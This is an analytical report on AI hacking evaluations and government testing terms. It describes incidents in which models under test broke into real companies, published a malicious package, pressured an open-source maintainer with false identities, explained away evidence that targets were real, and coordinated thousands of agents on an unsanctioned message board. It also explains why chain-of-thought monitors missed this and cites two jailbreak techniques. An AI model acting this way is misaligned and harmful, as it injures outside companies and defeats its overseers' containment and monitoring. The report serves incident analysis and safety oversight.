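Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides secret text, the flag, on a machine and asks the agent to break in and find it. Harder versions use a cyber range, a network that imitates a real organisation's systems. The sandbox holds the hacking tools, the targets and the machine that runs the agent's commands.

A sandbox needs one boundary with the evaluator's own systems and another with the internet. Evaluators often build the first from virtual machines, which imitate computers in software and isolate a program from the real computer it runs on. The second depends on network settings. Either boundary can hold while the other is open. The sandbox always needs a connection to the developer's API, because the agent can't work without the model.

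Testers switch off the developer's safety classifiers, as in other capability tests, because a filter could stop an attack partway. The model may still have its safety training, as the Claude models in Irregular's tests did, so it isn't necessarily a helpful-only model. With the classifiers off in those tests, only that training and the network settings were there to keep the agent away from real systems.

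Some evaluators allow internet access because real attackers have it. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, as a human hacker would. Irregular argues that some scenarios are less realistic without the internet, so a test without it might understate what criminals could do with the released model.

An evaluator could instead copy the likely tools into the sandbox beforehand, but it would have to guess which ones the agent will need. It could also allow connections only to approved sites. That is safer than open access, but many software sites let users publish files as well as download them, so the network controls have to allow downloads while blocking uploads.

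### Four incidents in Irregular's environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was running the test itself, and the model mainly behind the incident was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release.

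The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, all involving environments from Irregular.

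In one incident, the invented company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. None of the three companies had detected the activity.

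In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its earlier search had missed. These showed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

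The incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, which made them easy to miss. Before they occurred, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6), and a 1% sample about a 6% chance.

In all four incidents, Anthropic stated in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. A model relying on the prompt would have had reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise.

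Anthropic at first thought that the models' belief in a false description of their environment explained most of what had happened, and described the incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also attributes the incidents to this false description. But by September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

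In reruns, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its transcript, after editing what the model had seen to make it clearer that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its behaviour didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence of a real system was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system.

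The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had realised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer prompt might have prevented its attacks. Mythos 5 had ignored so many signs that relying on better wording would have been unwise. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on an isolated network.

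### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the invented company name used in the simulation. Irregular normally checks that such names don't belong to real organisations, but this time it missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. The problems arose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for people to read them.

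This account doesn't fully agree with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The two accounts also leave unclear why the connection was open. Anthropic refers both to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about and to a misunderstanding between them. If Irregular meant to provide internet access and Anthropic didn't realise, the companies needed to communicate better, but if nobody meant to provide it, they needed a technical check.

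Outside experts criticised Irregular for leaving out basic facts, including the number of incidents. Irregular argued that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The criticism is fair, because each company whose systems an agent breaks into is harmed separately, whatever the cause.

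Other developers had the same problem in Irregular's evaluations. In the case OpenAI disclosed, one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into a company during an Irregular evaluation. Irregular wouldn't say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

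### AISI's incident

AISI ran its test from 25 to 28 July 2026 to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

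In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to trick other people into running harmful code, and left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol used real accounts and services outside the range while looking for a way in. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

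Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs weren't independent, since later agents reused what it had left behind. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and nobody has asked the model to hack anything.

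On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the alert came late. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the main sequence lasted 34.5 hours. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation while it ran.

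AISI lists several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the intended scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. AISI had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such instructions.

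### A misconfiguration and an outdated decision

Some of these cases were not escapes, though press reports often describe them all that way. After Anthropic's disclosure, Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models had not escaped, because the connection was already open. AISI's agents did not break out of their sandbox either, and did not try to. AISI had opened the sandbox's boundary with the internet, and the boundary with AISI's own systems held.

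| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt stated | A simulation with no internet access; no limits on targets | Which networks to attack and some systems to avoid; no rules for using the internet |
| Developer's cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| How the activity came to light | Anthropic's search of old transcripts | General security monitoring |
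| Time before discovery | Up to about seven months | Up to about three days |

The two causes call for different remedies. If Irregular had checked before each run that the network was sealed, it would have found the open connection. AISI's network would have passed the same check because it was set up as AISI intended. When models were weaker, AISI had decided that the benefits of internet access outweighed the risk, and it admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An evaluator can avoid this by making someone justify internet access again for each new model.

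AISI had reasons to reconsider sooner. In March 2026, it published a benchmark that measures how well agents can break out of sandboxes. On 21 July, four days before the test began, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats to pass a test is more likely to misuse an open connection if that helps it succeed. Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing, and thought attacks on real targets were entirely to be expected with the classifiers also off.

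Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more sympathetic. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but said it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against grouping incidents with different causes, but saw the lack of monitoring as a common failure. Monitoring would have helped in both cases, since the agents worked for many hours before anyone noticed.

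### Who was responsible?

Anthropic and Irregular each controlled part of the setup that failed in Irregular's tests. Anthropic supplied the model, turned off the classifiers and stated in the prompt that there was no internet access. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional name. Either company could have tested the connection and found that the model did have internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that both could also have monitored the logs live or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

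Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good way to get problems fixed, because it gives the company no excuse to wait for its partner. But it doesn't settle who should compensate the companies whose systems the models entered, none of which had agreed to take part in any test. Neither the developers nor Irregular answered The Record's questions about possible legal action or contact from the police.

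AISI had more control over its own incident because it wrote the task, ran the machines and chose to allow internet access. But the developers had let AISI disable their classifiers and knew more about how their models behaved. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards. A developer that knows a model tends to pursue tasks recklessly should tell evaluators before they connect the model to anything.

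The fairest general rule is that each party answers for what it controls. The evaluator should be responsible for the network, since only it can see how the machines are connected. The developer should be responsible for its model's known tendencies and for asking for proof that the sandbox is sealed before it issues keys to a version without safeguards. Someone also has to compare the prompt with the network, and the contract should specify which organization employs that person.

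A developer can also stop a dangerous run remotely by cancelling the API key, but it may have agreed not to read the commands that would alert it to the danger. In that case, the evaluator could monitor the run itself and have a way to reach someone at the developer at any hour.

Quick notice matters between companies too, because one evaluator may use the same environment to test several developers' models. Anthropic found its incidents by Friday 24 July and told Irregular on Monday 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI says AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after the alarm. If a contract had required notice within hours, OpenAI could have begun checking its other tests sooner.

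OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its terms for outside testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies high-risk tests, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping a run. It was also meant to set clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

### Changes to networks, monitoring and test design

Anthropic also briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations while it added protections. It moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for weaknesses in the software that separates the virtual machines. A review of recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, although none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

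AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. Staff must justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. AISI is also adding checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

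Anthropic and AISI are both adding live monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

Monitoring a hacking test is harder than monitoring ordinary use, because the agent is supposed to attack things. Irregular says most existing monitors flag permitted attacks too. If an evaluator conducts 10,000 runs of 300 steps each, and the monitor wrongly flags one step in 10,000, the monitor will raise about 300 false alarms, perhaps alongside a single real incident. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before it offered its testing services.

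A sealed network makes containment much easier. If the agent may connect only to the simulated targets and the model's API, any other connection is a violation, and a simple rule can block it without anyone having to judge whether the attack was legitimate. An evaluator that gives the agent internet access to make the test more realistic therefore loses both a barrier and its most reliable way to detect violations.

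Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on transcripts of the incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors designed to review the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An evaluator should therefore also monitor network traffic, which shows where a connection goes regardless of the model's reasoning.

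Better training can reduce the risk, but not reliably enough to replace containment. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real situations. However, AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

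Isolation can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated that incident at OpenAI's offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Evaluators who run thousands of copies of a model at once therefore have to seal each sandbox and stop the copies from communicating with each other.

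METR wants AI companies to log such misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, and AISI intends to have METR review its own. Most of the public evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations involved, whose first accounts can be very incomplete, as Anthropic's change of view between July and September shows.

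### The European Commission's inquiries

In October 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

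On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

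The act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research activities and the models were under test. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute the act's reach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption makes more sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory than for one in which a model breaks into an outsider's database. If it covers both, the act will protect outsiders least when a model has the fewest safeguards. Even if the Commission wins that argument, the reported investigations concern only the two developers, not Irregular, which built the environments in which Anthropic's incidents took place.

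## Terms for government testers

Government testers run many of the same experiments as private ones, but a developer that gives them access is dealing with a state that may also regulate it, buy its products or be hostile to it. The European Commission can demand documents from OpenAI and fine the company for withholding them, whereas a private evaluator such as METR can only request them.

### What changes when the tester is a state

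A private scientist can compare a model's answer about weapons with the published literature. If the answer goes beyond that literature, only someone who knows the classified facts can tell whether the model has worked out something dangerous or made something up. For this reason, Anthropic has tested Claude's nuclear knowledge with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads. Intelligence agencies may also know which skills a hostile group lacks, so testers can test the model for those skills first.

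Work with classified information takes place in facilities whose networks have no connection to the public internet. Testers can send unclassified prompts to the developer's API from outside and bring the answers in for experts to grade. Prompts that contain classified information can't leave the facility, so someone has to put a copy of the model's weights on a machine inside, and the developer loses the control that an API gives it.

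Government staff who handle secrets need a security clearance. To grant one, investigators examine things a developer can't easily check, such as foreign contacts and intelligence files. The penalties for leaking are also harsher than those in a confidentiality agreement. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. But a clearance can take months to get, and most of a developer's staff don't have one, so a government that finds a flaw may be unable to tell the engineers exactly what it is.

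Developers also have less control over what a government does with their information. Freedom-of-information laws let people request official records. These laws usually exempt trade secrets, but officials and courts decide what qualifies.

Politics can interfere with the testing body. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as head of CAISI, the American testing centre. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), White House officials objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, although Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over temporarily. A developer that relied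 on an informal understanding with one director would have had to renegotiate it with the next.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Their best-known term gives the government access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes this term and notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

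CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may test models before and after release and do other research with the companies, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members come from bodies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

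This arrangement brings in expertise that CAISI is too small to employ itself. But a developer that signs with one agency may be giving several others access to a model without safeguards. The announcement doesn't specify whether the other agencies' evaluators use the model themselves or only see the results, which greatly affects how many people could leak or misuse it.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. The total doesn't show how many took place before release or how thorough they were. SecureWorld reports that CAISI's work with Anthropic uncovered two useful findings: a user could get around an Anthropic model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

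### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies a larger role in testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners.

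The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe it as ending at public release. If those partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public might get the model more than six weeks after the government first received it.

The director of the NSA, America's electronic spy agency, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones the framework covers. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, has only a consulting role in designing the framework. Because the test measures hacking, the framework might not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement.

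Under the order, the government's access must come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how officials use and disclose what they receive. These are the right subjects, including insider risk, because a cleared official could steal a model too. But the order leaves the details of what is "appropriate" to the framework. It also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

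### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that is suing the government, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department later let some undisclosed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

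This was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. Because API customers never receive the weights, it is legally unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. US export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software.

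The government and Anthropic disagree about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, argued for the government that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown it could bypass Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

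An independent test might have settled much of this argument. Instead, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Even so, a government that shuts down a product worldwide should be able to point to a test that its own experts have repeated. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standard way to evaluate such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies when officials find a problem.

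### A framework nobody outside may read

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Protect Democracy's filing quotes an unnamed White House official telling Axios that the document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The same filing collects what journalists learned from people briefed on White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently doesn't define either condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and even the company's employees would face restrictions on using it. These restrictions would reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for engineers to fix problems the government found.

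Protect Democracy requested the text of the government's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 were messages to AI companies specifying which partners could use a model before release.

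The government has a fair argument for keeping the partners' names secret. It derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and thieves could use a list of everyone with early access to choose targets. Its case for withholding the rules is weaker. To withhold the framework, it relied partly on an exemption that covers only properly classified information, although the official quoted in August had implied that the document was unclassified. The government could keep a classified hacking test secret and still publish how long it may hold a model and who may use it.

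| Term | CAISI's agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models", in the 2024 wording | Closed models above a classified threshold |
| Start of access | Before release; no fixed period made public | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Safeguards | Frequently reduced or removed | Unknown |
| Place of testing | May include classified environments | Reportedly a high-security environment with logged access |
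| Officials with access | Evaluators from across government may take part | Reportedly several parts of the administration |
| Limits on using the model | Unknown | Required by the order; details unknown |
| Deletion of outputs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sharing with allied governments | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consequence of a bad result | Voluntary improvements; anything further unknown | Unknown |

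### How Britain's AISI gets access

AISI has no legal power to demand a model and tests by agreement with developers. In its published 2024 approach to evaluations, it describes itself as a second check on their work rather than a regulator. It chooses models partly by how dangerous they are likely to be and how widely available they will be. It doesn't certify any model as safe. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests, and it leaves proprietary and security-sensitive material out of its published results.

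AISI describes its staff vetting in its job advertisements. Everyone must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions, all of which a careful private employer could also check. AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for the next level, a counter-terrorist check, which includes a search of the Security Service's records, and some posts require further vetting. The counter-terrorist check usually requires three years' residence in Britain, which is a drawback for an institute that competes for researchers from around the world.

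The code names and lists of named staff described earlier limit how many officials at AISI know that a particular model exists. But AISI is part of a government department, so the public can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act has an absolute exemption for information that the government received in confidence and could be sued for revealing. The exemption for commercial interests is weaker, because officials have to weigh it against the public interest. A developer therefore has good reason to agree in writing which material is confidential before it hands anything over.

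None of this guarantees that the testing itself is secure. AISI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents acted against real targets on the internet, did not involve disloyal staff.

### American export controls and foreign testers

Almost everyone at a foreign institute is a foreign national under American rules, so the letter to Anthropic, as written, would have barred AISI's staff from Mythos 5. A licence could have allowed an exception, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic or the British government asked for one.

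How much a similar order would hinder AISI depends on what the order controls. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any access to it. AISI could continue ordinary API tests under a ban on exporting the weights, since it doesn't receive them. A ban on dangerous outputs would hinder a tester much more than it would most customers, because a hacking evaluation tries to produce those outputs. A ban on all access would force AISI to stop any tests in progress.

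The British government can't prevent this, whatever its agreement with the developer. AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July, so its loss of access was temporary. The secret framework may contain a rule on foreign testers. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public doesn't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House won't disclose whether any foreign government is a trusted partner.

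The US government has sensible reasons to want a say, because an allied institute's copy of a hacking transcript is another copy that spies could steal. But AISI has more experience with these tests than most American agencies, and a model's flaws affect users in every country. An export licence that named AISI in advance, set its security requirements and covered a whole family of models would let it keep testing during an emergency, when its results would be most useful.

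### The EU's power to demand a model

The European Union has written its terms into law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI sells, through its AI Office.

Article 92 of the act lets the AI Office evaluate such a model to check whether the provider is complying with the act, if the documents the office has already requested aren't enough. The office may also investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to support a request for white-box access, though it doesn't mention weights.

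A request from the EU AI Office for access to a model must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. Before making a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. They must have up-to-date expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work objectively. The act doesn't require them to have a security clearance. The independence rule could exclude some of the people who know the work best if the Commission decides that taking a developer's money, or perhaps even its free computing credit, means an evaluator isn't independent.

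Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the act, including these experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it, a requirement missing from the contract excerpts OpenAI has published. But Article 78 doesn't define adequate security for a file of working attacks, or specify when a transcript is no longer needed if a developer might challenge the findings in court.

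The bigger limitation for pre-release testing is that Article 92 mainly gives the Commission power over released models, because the act exempts research and testing. To see a model earlier, the Commission has to negotiate like anyone else. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the Mythos model announced in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

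European and American law could also conflict. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the US government had forbidden foreigners to use, the developer would risk a European fine for refusing and criminal penalties in the US for agreeing. The EU and the US would have to agree on a licence for the Commission's testers, because neither Article 78 nor a promise of confidentiality would resolve the conflict.

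### Can a developer refuse?

Critics on the left and right regard the American framework as compulsory in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the action against Anthropic as a threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order was establishing a preapproval system from the start.

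Their best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that officials had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, which suggests that OpenAI had needed its approval.

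The evidence is weaker on whether a developer may refuse a test. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, and by Sacks's account its offence was continuing to sell a flawed product. No developer is known to have refused the government pre-release access and suffered for it. The order states that it does not compel developers, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from Congress. Companies also have reasons to cooperate. SecureWorld points out that cooperating lets them help define what counts as safe AI, and that government interest in the danger can increase demand for security products.

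Refusing could nonetheless be very expensive. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, while the American shutdown lasted 18 days. Anthropic probably lost much less than 18 days' revenue because it could still sell its older models, but an equally long order covering all of a company's models would cost more than the largest European fine. The Commission must also give reasons and hear the company before it imposes a fine, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes.

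Britain's system is the most voluntary by this test. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, and nobody has reported any penalty. Because developers can refuse access, AISI's testing has gaps. Voluntary access in the United States has the same weakness, and the Congressional Research Service warns that major developers could decline to take part.

Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues against required tests, which it says would slow American companies and could help large ones suppress open-source rivals.

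An open legal duty would be fairer than a voluntary system backed by unspoken threats. The developer would know what it had to provide and could go to court if officials asked for more. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the current American arrangement an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Unspoken threats are also bad for security, because a company that fears retaliation cannot easily insist that officials log their access or delete their files.

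### Testers who might want the capability

An intelligence agency that finds a model can break into phones has several lawful uses for that ability, while a private evaluator has none. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it now decides which models the June framework covers. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, an agency that also spies.

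Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The administration had already fought Anthropic over how the armed forces could use Claude. According to SecureWorld, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer in such a dispute might reasonably worry that lending a helpful-only model for testing would give officials capabilities it had refused to sell them.

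Nobody has shown that American testers have misused a model in this way. Officials say the purpose is defensive, and the order also created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The government can also buy advanced models openly, so an early test version may give it only a few weeks' lead and fewer refusals.

A government may use what it finds, and it may also fail to keep it secret. In 2017, an unknown group published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA had built around a flaw in Windows and kept secret for years. Criminals and foreign states then used it in attacks such as WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA's staff clearances and classified facilities did not prevent this. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the order, that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems gives attackers a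 reason to target those systems.

Governments still have to do some of this testing, because nobody else can judge an answer against classified facts. Their agreements could require testers to use an unreleased model only for evaluation, keep their accounts separate from those of staff who carry out hacking operations, and meet a deadline for telling software makers about any flaws the model finds. Publishing these limits would reveal nothing about the model. Developers can check compliance when the test runs through their API, but not when it runs inside a classified facility. There, an inspector with clearance but no role in intelligence operations would have to read the logs for them.

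## Who decides what testers may publish

Developers usually read an evaluator's report before the public does. Contracts often call this step "review" or "approval", and those words cover several different powers. How far a reader can trust the report depends on which of those powers the developer had.

### Four powers over a report

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model completed seven of ten simulated attacks. If the developer has a right to check facts, it can point out that two of the runs used an old checkpoint, and the evaluator decides whether to change the figure. A right to remove confidential details lets the developer delete the name of a training technique. A right to delay lets the developer hold the report until after the launch, and a veto lets it prevent publication.

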